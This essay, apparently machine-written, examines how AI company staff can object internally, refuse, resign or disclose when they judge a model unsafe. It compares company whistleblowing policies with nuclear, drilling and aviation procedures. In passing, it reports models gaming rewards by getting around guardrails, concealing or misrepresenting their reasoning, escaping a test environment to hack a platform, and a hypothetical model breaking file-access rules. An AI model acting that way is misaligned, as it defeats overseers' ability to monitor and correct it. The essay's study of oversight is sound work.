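# Refusal, Disclosure and Unilateral Action by AI Developers and Employees Who Find Unsafe Systems

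## What someone who finds an unsafe AI system can do

People and companies may turn to refusal, disclosure or unilateral action when they judge an AI system unsafe and someone with authority over it intends to carry on. Most of these people are engineers, researchers and testers at the companies that build large AI models. A hospital or police force that uses such a model can face the same choice. So can the developer itself, when its tests turn out badly and its rivals are about to release their models.

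Other professions faced this problem earlier. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects barred its members from designing execution chambers or cells meant for long solitary confinement. The decision came at the end of a campaign that Raphael Sperry had launched in 2003, according to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023). In November 2026 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that staff at these two leading AI developers think some of their employers' unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Her more than two dozen sources disagree on a remedy. According to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some think the problem can be fixed, others want training halted, and the debate extends to keeping future models for internal use only. The employees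 are unnamed, so outsiders can hardly check their claims.

### Who makes the finding, and what counts as one

An employee of the developer usually sees the most, including test logs, internal versions of the model and release plans. A contractor, such as an outside tester hired to attack a model before release, may see the same failure with less context, and works under a contract that the client can decline to renew. The developer as a company has found the problem once the result reaches someone who can act on its behalf. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system built by another, tends to know little about how the system works internally but a good deal about how it affects people.

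Some failures appear only once a system is in use. Prospect, drawing on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), describes a system in Los Angeles that matched homeless people to housing. Applicants could improve their chances by documenting a dependency on illegal drugs, but the police could easily access that information. The system counted an applicant who ended up in jail as a success because it classed jail as "secure housing", and a developer's test built on the same definition would have passed the system.

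People may call an AI system unsafe because of a measured failure, a suspicion or a general fear, and these grounds differ greatly in strength. A measured failure comes from a repeatable test that records how often a particular model did something forbidden under specific conditions. A suspicion also concerns a particular system, but nobody has yet measured the problem. For instance, a tester might notice that a model's explanations seem written to please her. A general fear concerns AI as such, or the speed of its development, and no result on a single model would settle it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 over a general fear that AI could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling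 with our lives'*, adds that key colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

Measurement makes a claim about a danger easier to check, but it doesn't make the danger greater. A measured failure can be as minor as misreading 3% of invoices. Prospect still recommends that critics spend less time on hypothetical machine superintelligence and more on harm that has already happened. Its example is the arrest of Robert Williams, a black man in Michigan whom police held for 30 hours after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. This is a fair rule when the possible harms are of similar size, but someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone has a reason to reject it.

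Someone testing the newest models may have decent evidence that something is wrong but find it hard to measure. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to collect the reward by getting around guardrails. Researchers have relied on the reasoning that models write out as they work to catch this, but Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays from the Axios report that some advanced systems conceal that reasoning or give misleading accounts of it. Failures of this general kind have already happened outside the laboratory. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face.

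### The acts, in order of force

"Force" here means how far an act takes a decision away from the people in charge of it. Internal objection has the least force, because someone who tells her manager, writes a memo or asks for more tests leaves the decision with them.

The next option is conscientious refusal, which means openly declining to do particular work because one believes it is wrong, without trying to stop others from doing it. A refusal can be narrow. Prospect describes the case of Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at MIT whose team was working on algorithms that recommend whether a defendant should go free before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that the work risked perpetuating a greater injustice. The team stopped modelling defendants and modelled judges instead, estimating the risk that they would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty. A weaker alternative to refusal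 is work-to-rule, in which a person does only what her duties strictly require and deceives nobody about it.

Someone who resigns withdraws all of their work at once. They resign in protest if they say publicly that they are leaving because of the employer's conduct.

Disclosure involves people outside the organisation. A protected disclosure is a report of danger or wrongdoing that the law forbids the employer to punish. An unauthorised disclosure shares confidential information without the employer's permission and outside any legally protected channel. The most extreme option is interference, which means acting without authority to delay, damage or stop a system or project, for example by cutting off a training run or corrupting its data.

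An action's place in this order is a poor guide to how much the person risks or how well it works. Someone who resigns loses a salary, while someone who reports confidentially to a regulator may lose nothing if the protection holds. An objection from the right engineer can stop a release that ten resignations would not have stopped. People also don't have to try the milder actions first. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants staff to object "loudly and clearly" inside the companies and sometimes to quit and speak in public as well, partly because he doubts that governments will always act in time.

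A company can delay a stage of development. According to Business Today, Anthropic put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for a recent model to strengthen security. A company can also withhold a finished model from all or most users, or withdraw a system already in use. One option under discussion is to offer the most advanced systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Any of these steps counts as unilateral restraint if competitors have not agreed to do the same. Withholding a model does not end the danger if the company keeps running it internally. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Deployers can also stop using a system. By 2023, according to Prospect, more than 20 US cities and states had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition software, though some later reversed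 the decision.

### Three distinctions

Most disputes about these acts concern whether the person withholds her own contribution or stops other people, whether she has the authority to act, and whether she acts openly.

| Act | Withholds or stops others | Authority | Open or covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Neither: it aims to persuade | Normally yes | Open to the employer |
| Refusal of a task | Withholds | Often not from the employer | Open |
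| Resignation | Withholds | Yes, subject to notice | Open; public if in protest |
| Protected disclosure | May lead others to stop the work | From the law, whatever the employer wants | Open to the recipient, sometimes confidential |
| Unauthorised disclosure | May lead others to stop the work | No | Either |
| Interference | Stops others | No | Either |
| Company delay or withholding | Withholds | Yes | Either |
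| Company withdrawal | Withholds, and so stops customers | Yes, subject to contracts | Usually open |

Authority to act can come from the employer or from the law, and the two may conflict, so a disclosure that angers an employer can still be lawful. Authority can also change how an act is classified. A worker who halts an operation on her own initiative is interfering with it, but she is doing her job if her employer has granted stop-work authority, a rule that lets workers halt operations they believe are unsafe and protects them from punishment. People can also disclose a danger openly while concealing their identities, as the employees who spoke to Mills did.

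A company that withdraws a model is making a decision about its own product, but a hospital that has built its records system around that model will experience the withdrawal as closer to a shutdown.

### Rawls on refusal and disobedience

Much of the vocabulary for these acts comes from political philosophy. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, a passage from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually with the aim of changing a law or policy. The person who commits it addresses the majority and appeals to principles of justice that the community already shares. She gives fair notice and accepts the legal penalty, which helps convince others that she is sincere. Conscientious refusal is "noncompliance with a more or less direct legal injunction or administrative order". Someone who refuses,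 such as a pacifist who declines to serve in the army, need not hope to change anyone's mind and may have religious grounds. If she hides her noncompliance, Rawls calls it conscientious evasion, as when someone covertly breaks a fugitive slave law. A militant thinks the whole system is deeply unjust, tries to disrupt it, and may avoid the penalty because he does not accept the authority behind it. Rawls grants that there is no sharp line between conscientious refusal and civil disobedience in actual situations.

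Rawls wrote about citizens of a nearly just democracy and the laws of its majority, whereas a manager's decision to release an AI model has no majority behind it. His distinction between refusal and evasion still applies well enough by analogy. An evaluator who tells her manager that she will not sign a safety report is refusing, while a colleague who lets the report go missing is evading.

Rawls also holds that civil disobedience should normally wait until ordinary appeals have failed, but that refusal often need not. A soldier, for example, does not have to carry out an inherently evil command while he waits for a higher authority to hear him. By this reasoning, an engineer may decline a task before she has tried every internal channel, provided that the task really is that bad. That condition matters because Rawls would mostly limit civil disobedience to clear and substantial injustices,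 such as denying a minority the vote. He thinks that when a judgement depends on speculative theory and a mass of statistics, reasonable people differ and self-interest is hard to rule out. Many claims about AI danger are of this type, though claims about a measured failure are less so than general fears.

Disclosure doesn't fit this scheme well. A person who tells a regulator about a failed test gives outsiders information they lacked, but she isn't refusing an order, and if the law protects her, she isn't breaking the law. Other philosophers have questioned parts of the scheme. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* treats publicity, nonviolence and fidelity to law as less central than people sometimes assume. Brownlee (2012), in *Conscientious Objection and Civil Disobedience*, disputes the common liberal view that private objectors have a stronger claim to moral rights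 and legal defences than people who engage in civil disobedience. If Brownlee is right, an employee who quietly steps aside does not automatically deserve more protection than one who goes public.

### Hirschman on exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a simpler division, which applies to firms as well as states. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) divides responses to an unsatisfactory relationship into exit, which means withdrawing from it, and voice, which means trying to improve it through communication. A person can use both. Exit is all or nothing, whereas voice can range "from faint grumbling to violent protest", in a passage quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*. Loyalty, the third term in the title of his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, is an attachment to the organisation that makes a member slower to leave and readier to complain. The complaint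 carries more weight if the listener knows that the member could leave.

Hirschman saw that some exits are incomplete. A customer who changes her brand of soap no longer has to deal with the old one, but someone who leaves an organisation whose product affects everybody still lives with that product. She may really be choosing between speaking from inside and speaking from outside. Coxon's announcement on X was both exit and voice. Refusing one task while keeping the job is a small exit. Interference doesn't fit naturally into either category, since a person who disables a system has neither left nor tried to persuade anyone.

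### An invented case: the evaluator

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator works for a company that will release a new model in ten days. She runs 200 tests, each with rules about which files and tools the model may use, and the model breaks those rules in 6 of them. She reports this to her manager, who says that the safeguards around the model are enough and that the release will go ahead.

She measured a failure rate of 3%. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate under those test conditions is roughly 1% to 6%. Halving the width of that range would take about 800 runs. At 3%, a user who ran the model 23 times would have about an even chance of seeing the failure at least once. The rate in ordinary use could be lower if she designed her tests to provoke the model, or higher if users give it longer tasks and more tools.

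These figures don't contradict her manager's claim, which is about the share of such acts that the safeguards catch. If they catch 90%, three runs in a thousand still end in an unblocked breach, and if they catch 99%, three in ten thousand do. Six incidents are too few to show which rate is right. If the company replayed all six with the safeguards on, safeguards that miss 40% of such acts would still catch every one about one time in twenty. The manager may have better evidence, from earlier models or from tests she has not seen, but so far he has not shown it to her.

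## Staying and objecting inside the company

The evaluator whose manager wants to release anyway may be wrong about the danger, and her colleagues are best able to show her that. They can read her logs and rerun her tests with the safeguards on. If she is right, they can retrain the model, restrict its tools or move the release date. A regulator or journalist with the same six transcripts could do almost none of this without asking the company for the model, and the company would choose what to hand over.

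Some evidence is risky to share, such as a transcript showing how a model got past its restrictions, because it helps anyone who wants to do the same. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a hypothetical engineer who finds a severe flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. The paper suggests that an ethics board could act as her trusted contact and take the case to the directors, so that sensitive details stay with the company or a body under contract to it.

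People who leave also lose their say in the next decision. An evaluator who was right about one model gets a better hearing on the next. She can object first and still resign later, but resigning usually ends her chance to object internally. A tester whose reports nobody reads loses little by leaving, although the effect of her departure also depends on who would replace her.

She also promised, when she took the job, to keep the company's secrets and work in good faith, and colleagues showed her unreleased models on that basis. She has a reason to keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Here, that means giving the company a fair chance to answer before she works against it.

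The philosopher Ronald Duska has argued that a company is not a proper object of loyalty, because it exists to make money and will drop employees when that suits it. He may be right, but people can be bound by promises to those they feel no loyalty towards. A better objection to the argument from promises is that nobody can sign away the interests of people outside the contract, so an employee's agreement cannot oblige her to help hide a serious danger from users. If the company has published a safety framework, it has made promises too, and an employee who insists on the framework is asking her employer to keep its word. The argument from promises therefore supports objecting inside the company first, but it weakens when internal objections have no effect.

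### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI has the most complete public rules on raising concerns. It published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns.

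Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should normally raise a safety concern in the ordinary meetings about research, products and launches. They can also take it at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs and can use to exchange messages with anonymous reporters. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the issue is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people are already handling, and take no further action. Otherwise it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

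OpenAI states that this review of safety concerns is not a formal investigation, but it does formally investigate reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge those reports within two business days, gather documents, interview the people involved and give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. It may also tell the board's Audit Committee. AIWI counts these timelines among the main improvements in the new policy, but they apply only to reports of misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI commits to telling the person who raised the concern when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

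An employee's treatment therefore depends heavily on how Compliance classifies her report. An intentional violation of OpenAI's AI safety policies counts as misconduct, while "insufficient mitigations" for a known risk count as a safety concern. The evaluator's complaint looks like a safety concern. Her manager has judged the safeguards adequate, and Compliance could find that he was the right person to judge and had enough information.

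AIWI found that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It still found no way to appeal an outcome, no account of how independent Compliance is from executives and lawyers, and no published measures of whether the system works. California law also requires monthly updates for people who report concerns and quarterly summaries for directors, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes. OpenAI doesn't expressly commit to either in the policy, though it may provide them in practice.

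Anthropic's published channel is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company released its procedure for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework. Staff can report anonymously through an outside platform, which they can open from a personal device and after leaving the company. In the 2025 versions of the framework, Anthropic said that reports would go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who would update the board on substantial cases. Complaints about that officer could go to the board.

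A model can satisfy every requirement of such a framework and still worry the person who tested it. Anthropic said that its wider whistleblowing policy covers credible concerns of this sort, as well as pressure to suppress them. It said so in a survey reply to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, which tabulated companies' replies in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic had not published the wider policy, so outsiders could not check its description.

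Google DeepMind works under its parent company's general rules. In its Code of Conduct, Google tells staff to contact a manager, Human Resources, the Ethics & Business Integrity team or the Alphabet Helpline. For misconduct by the chief executive, his direct reports or senior vice presidents, they can also write by post to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board, with or without giving their name. On its helpline page, Alphabet warns that it cannot contact people who report anonymously, so they have to check back. An anonymous evaluator who does not check back could miss a question about her test set-up, and her complaint could fail as a result.

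None of this is specific to AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers dangerous models, but its governance section is a single paragraph that refers to "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" and doesn't specify where a researcher can take a disputed result. In the survey, Google said that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that people who file reports may go to regulators if it misses those deadlines. These are the strongest stated commitments of the three companies, but nobody outside Google can read the policy that contains them. Google cited its Code as a public policy, while Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) concluded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy and had not explained why.

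There are no public figures on how many safety concerns have passed through these channels or changed a release. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies. Even where deadlines exist, they are poorly suited to a release due in ten days.

### Procedures in nuclear regulation, drilling and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a formal procedure for staff who disagree on technical matters. An engineer who disagrees with a draft document can decline to concur with it. She writes down her reasons, the responsible manager answers in writing, and both papers stay with the document when an official decides whether to sign.

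If the agency has already decided, the engineer can file a differing professional opinion. She describes the agency's position, her own position and what could go wrong if the agency does not change its view. A programme manager checks that the filing qualifies. A senior official then appoints a small panel of people who did not help make the original decision, and she can propose candidates for one seat. The panel interviews her, finalises a summary of the dispute and writes a report. The official issues a written decision, which she can appeal to the agency's top management. The NRC can later release the file to the public if she wants it to.

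NRC staff use the procedure only a handful of times in most years, and they often lose. Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could survive newly estimated earthquakes. The NRC rejected his view and then his appeal in 2014. Joram Hopenfeld had somewhat more success, though it took about a decade. In the early 1990s he began to dispute the agency's rules for leaving cracked steam generator tubes in service. In 2001 the NRC's outside advisory committee accepted the agency's general approach but found enough merit in several of his points to call for more research. Staff surveys have found that many NRC employees doubt the process or fear that using it would hurt their careers.

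An AI laboratory could fairly easily copy the NRC's written answer, the panel member from the dissenter's own list and the appeal to someone above the manager, but it would find it harder to match the panel's independence. The NRC has no product to sell, whereas many senior people at an AI company own shares in it and have a stake in the launch. NRC panels can also check a claim against decades of engineering codes, while AI developers still disagree about what breach rate would be acceptable. The NRC process takes months, so a laboratory would need either a version that takes days or a rule that the release waits for the panel's decision.

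Offshore drilling has a faster procedure. US rules in force since 2013 require operators to give everyone on a facility the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. A worker who sees such a danger tells the people doing the job, who must stop at once, and the person in charge of the job makes sure they stop safely. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that there is no imminent danger, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

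The rules followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when workers on the rig already had authority to stop the job. While testing whether they had sealed the well, the crew saw unexpected pressure readings. Their authority to stop did not help much because the readings were ambiguous, and the crew talked themselves into an innocent explanation and went on. The blowout that followed killed 11 people. Companies seldom publish how often workers stop a job or how often the stops were justified, so there is little systematic evidence that the authority prevents accidents.

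Stopping may be technically easier in AI than on a rig. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can pause a run and restart from the last copy, losing time and money but little of the work. Judging whether a danger is "imminent" is harder. A 3% failure rate in a test is less clearly an emergency than a fire on deck, and an evaluator could reasonably hesitate to halt a release over it. The company would have to write a trigger in advance, for instance that any evaluator may hold a release when the model breaks a file-access rule and the safeguards fail to block it. Her manager would then have to give written reasons for going ahead, instead of her having to persuade him to stop.

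Aviation deals with a different problem, warnings that never reach the people who need them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misread an approach clearance. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their company, which alerted only its own pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, partly in response. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds the system, but NASA runs it because pilots didn't trust the regulator with their names.

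A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call with questions. They then remove the identifying details, send back the part of the form with the person's name, dated as proof of filing, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it. In return, the FAA will normally waive the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person filed within ten days and meets other conditions, such as having no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

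People file about 100,000 reports with NASA in a typical year, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The number of reports cannot show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a hazard.

The United case is the most useful part of this history for AI companies. If one laboratory finds that a safeguard fails, its competitors may be relying on the same safeguard, and they could learn of the failure through a shared body but not through a purely internal channel. Anonymity would be much harder to protect, though, since perhaps a dozen people have seen a given test on an unreleased model, and a report detailed enough to be useful would point to one of them. The penalty waiver would suit an engineer who misconfigured a test environment better than one whose dispute is with her boss. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a smaller service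 similar to the NASA system. Insiders can use it to put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information, but no regulator has promised them anything for doing so.

### Capture and neglect

Critics of voice doubt that good procedures are enough. They think a safety-minded employee at an AI company will slowly come to see things as the company does, or will keep her views and have no effect. Her views can shift without bribery, since her friends work at the company, much of her wealth may be in its shares, and people invite her to meetings because she is reasonable. Each compromise is small, and the colleagues who would have objected to it have often left.

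The main evidence for neglect comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, that his team had struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A member of the team told TechCrunch that the company often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised share.

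By one count from that May, seven safety researchers had left OpenAI in about six months. Their reasons differed, and not all of them left by choice. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says the company told him it fired him instead of warning him because of a memo he had written about security, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure. Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident the company would build safe AI, but praise from departing staff was weak evidence while OpenAI was using non-disparagement agreements.

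The Leike case at first seems discouraging for the evaluator, because Leike was an executive with a public commitment behind him and still could not get the computing power. Better channels would probably not have helped him. OpenAI says the Integrity Line opened in April 2024, a month before he left, but an anonymous hotline is of little use to someone whose disagreement with the leadership is already known. Under the 2026 policy, Compliance could class a dispute over computing power as a business decision made with the right people involved, since Leike was one of them.

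Her complaint is easier to win than his, however, because she wants an answer about one number, which a colleague could check in an afternoon, while he wanted the company to change its priorities for years. In the same statement, Leike told those who remained that he believed they could make the cultural change the company needed.

Internal objection can also fail without anyone silencing the objector. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a months-long campaign over whom Google should sell its technology to. In February 2026, Turner emailed three chief executives within the company, urging them to stop working with the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, and got no reply. Later that month he began trying to stop Google from selling AI to the US military without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A message on an internal channel drew more than 125 supportive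 reactions, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff. Google signed a deal without the restrictions, and Turner resigned.

This is his own account, and he acknowledges that readers cannot verify the private conversations he describes. His dispute was also about a customer and a contract, so no test result could have settled it. Still, his case shows how much support an objector can gather without anyone having to answer him. The 25 pages went to the right office, but Google had no procedure requiring it to reply.

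Schuett and colleagues write that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board.

In mid-2024, after the Superalignment departures, some critics asked 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, to take OpenAI off its job board. They cited the broken promise on computing power and the non-disparagement agreements, and said the company's structure did not let insiders improve it. They accepted that a few people with a clear plan and a strong sense of their own limits might do good there, but argued that a public job board would mostly reach others, including young people who had never had to resist pressure from an employer they admired.

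The head of the job board agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly and said he had lost confidence in its commitment to preventing the worst risks, but he kept some of its listings. He said the board had narrowed them to information security and direct safety work, and that a listing did not endorse the employer. He judged OpenAI team by team and said he would change his mind about its alignment team if the research it released did not match the description of its work. The non-profit later reworded its disclaimers.

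The critics' best reply was that a company can call a job "safety" when it mainly makes the product easier to sell, and an outsider reading the advertisement can't tell the difference. One commenter compared this to an environmental manager's job at an oil company, where good work may help the rest of the business carry on. The head of the job board had a reasonable answer for security staff, since thieves who steal a model are a danger whatever the company's motives. His answer was weaker for alignment roles, because published research can match its description without affecting what the company releases, and his test would not detect that.

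Defenders of voice also point out that the public record is lopsided, because newspapers report resignations over safety, but there is usually nothing to report when an engineer persuades her team to fix a fault. Nobody can infer from the known failures how often objections succeed. But the companies could correct the record by publishing figures, and since they haven't, it is slightly less reasonable to assume that the hidden cases are successes.

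The history of OpenAI's policy shows that companies can improve their internal channels. But the company published its rules only after the public dispute over its non-disparagement agreements, so the best internal procedure in the industry may owe a good deal to people who took their concerns outside the company.

An employee can guard against slow capture with little effort by writing down, while her judgement is fresh, what would convince her that objecting has failed, and giving the note to a friend who doesn't work in AI. The note won't make the company listen, but it makes it harder for her to loosen her criteria each time the company meets them.

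### What the evaluator should do

With ten days left, the evaluator should first try to prove herself wrong by asking a colleague who did not design the tests to rerun a sample and check that the six breaches are real. If a bug in the test set-up caused them, the matter would end without embarrassing anyone.

If the result stands, she should write to her manager, ask for the evidence behind his claim about the safeguards, and say what evidence would satisfy her. If the safeguards blocked 29 out of 29 recorded breaches, she could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of breaches like those, because safeguards that caught only 90% would block all 29 less than one time in twenty. To claim 99% with the same confidence, she would need them to block 299 out of 299. At her 3% breach rate, it would take nearly 1,000 runs to record 29 breaches and about 10,000 to record 299. Automated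 tests might produce the first 29 within the week. The breaches should also differ from one another, since she would learn little from 29 copies of the same mistake.

She next asks the company to hold the model back until the replays finish, or to ship it without the tools it misused. She also asks the manager to put his decision and reasons in writing and to attach her objection to the release file, as an NRC engineer would. He may refuse, but then the people above him can at least see that he gave no written answer.

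Before she goes over his head, she should talk to a lawyer of her own. AIWI advises this because company lawyers act for the company and an internal report can lead to retaliation. She can then escalate to whoever has the power to delay the release, stating the release date in the first line. At OpenAI, that means asking Compliance to refer the case to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. At Anthropic, she can use the published channel if releasing the model would breach the Responsible Scaling Policy. Otherwise, she has to rely on senior colleagues or the unpublished rules. At Google DeepMind, she would go to Ethics & Business Integrity, and should probably give her name, since anonymous reporters can easily miss a follow-up question.

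If the company still releases the model on schedule, she asks it to count unblocked breaches from the first day and to agree on a number at which it would withdraw the model. She stays at the company to read the counts, and she keeps her note about when to stop objecting where her friend can find it.

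## Refusing the work or resigning

The evaluator can keep objecting for a long time, but if the company wants her signature on the safety report, she has to sign, decline or leave. Declining or leaving won't stop the release by itself, since her manager can probably find someone else to sign. Anyone arguing for refusal therefore has to explain why it matters whether she takes part in a release that may happen without her.

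### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known explanation in 1973, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. The passage appears in University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*. Williams imagined George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that the job would otherwise go to someone with no scruples who would pursue the research with more zeal.

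Utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* sets out why, on this view, George should take the job. His family would gain and the weapons research would go more slowly. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates Williams' two objections. The first is that utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George has to answer for his rival's zeal. The second is that utilitarian reasoning threatens George's integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between what a person does and the commitments his life is built on. George would have to treat his opposition to chemical weapons as one preference among millions, and drop it whenever other people's plans meant that doing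 so would produce more well-being overall.

A utilitarian can reply that George would be miserable in the laboratory and that his misery counts too. Williams thought this reply was weak because, if taking the job is right, George has no good reason by utilitarian standards to feel bad about it, and it would be odd to let an irrational feeling settle the matter.

Williams made only a limited claim for integrity. In a companion case, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but objected to the idea that the answer was obvious. Integrity can also be used to defend bad commitments, since a researcher who has devoted his life to building superintelligence can appeal to it just as George does. The argument gives an employer a reason not to force people into work they find abhorrent,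 but it can't show that the work is wrong. Philosophers still dispute it, and Venkatesh's *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* defends utilitarianism against this objection and two others from the same essay.

### Degrees of complicity

Theories of complicity address how much responsibility each person who helped bears for a wrong. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intend to do their part in it, even when the group would have done the same without them. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If responsibility depended on making a difference, hardly any crew members would have been responsible.

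Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), grade an accomplice's blame by four factors, which they combine roughly as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how freely the accomplice acted and what she knew or should have known. Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Contribution depends on how close and how necessary her help was, and on whether anyone could undo it. Shared purpose is how far she wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. Nobody can put real numbers on these factors, but responsibility multiplies all the others, so an accomplice who could not have known what she was helping with bears no blame, however much she contributed. If she knowingly shares the wrongdoer's aim, she bears some blame even if her help was trivial.

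Suppose that releasing the evaluator's model would be wrong because nobody has shown that the safeguards catch enough of its breaches. An engineer who worked on pretraining bears only a small share of the blame for the release, even though there would be no model without her, because she did the work months before the test and the company could have used the model responsibly. Her share grows if she reads the test result and then starts training the next model for managers who ignored it, so her best reason to refuse concerns that next training run.

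The evaluator contributed little to the model but knows more about the failure than anyone. Her signature is essential to the release if company procedure requires an evaluator's approval, but it adds little if the report is only filed. In both cases, signing a statement she believes to be false would be wrong in itself, apart from any part it played in what others did wrong. Refusing to sign removes most of her share of the responsibility, but refusing to run tests would not, and it would leave everyone knowing less.

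The product manager who chose the release date, read the result and still wants to ship shares the purpose that makes the release wrong. Lepora and Goodin would probably count this manager as a joint wrongdoer, since they reserve complicity for people who assist a plan that others make and carry out. Not reading the report would do little to excuse the manager, who should have known what was in it.

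By these grades, the product manager has the most reason to refuse, but many of the best-known people to leave over AI safety have been safety researchers. They may worry more, or find it easier to explain why they left.

### What Wiener, Rotblat and Parnas refused

Three scientists often cited on this subject refused quite different things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to give a copy of a report he had written for the government during the war to a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company. In *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, Wiener (1947) told the researcher to ask the government for it. He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He thought that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect Americans. He added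 that he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

He had not always refused military work. During the war he developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. He admitted that the researcher could get the report elsewhere, and so his protest was only "pro forma". But he was glad of the chance to raise the issue, and he drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could decide for themselves what to do if they faced the same situation.

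Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, in December 1944. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that in March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He was shocked but stayed for about eight more months. He explained in an interview for the National Security Archive that he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. He asked to leave once he learned that they had abandoned their bomb.

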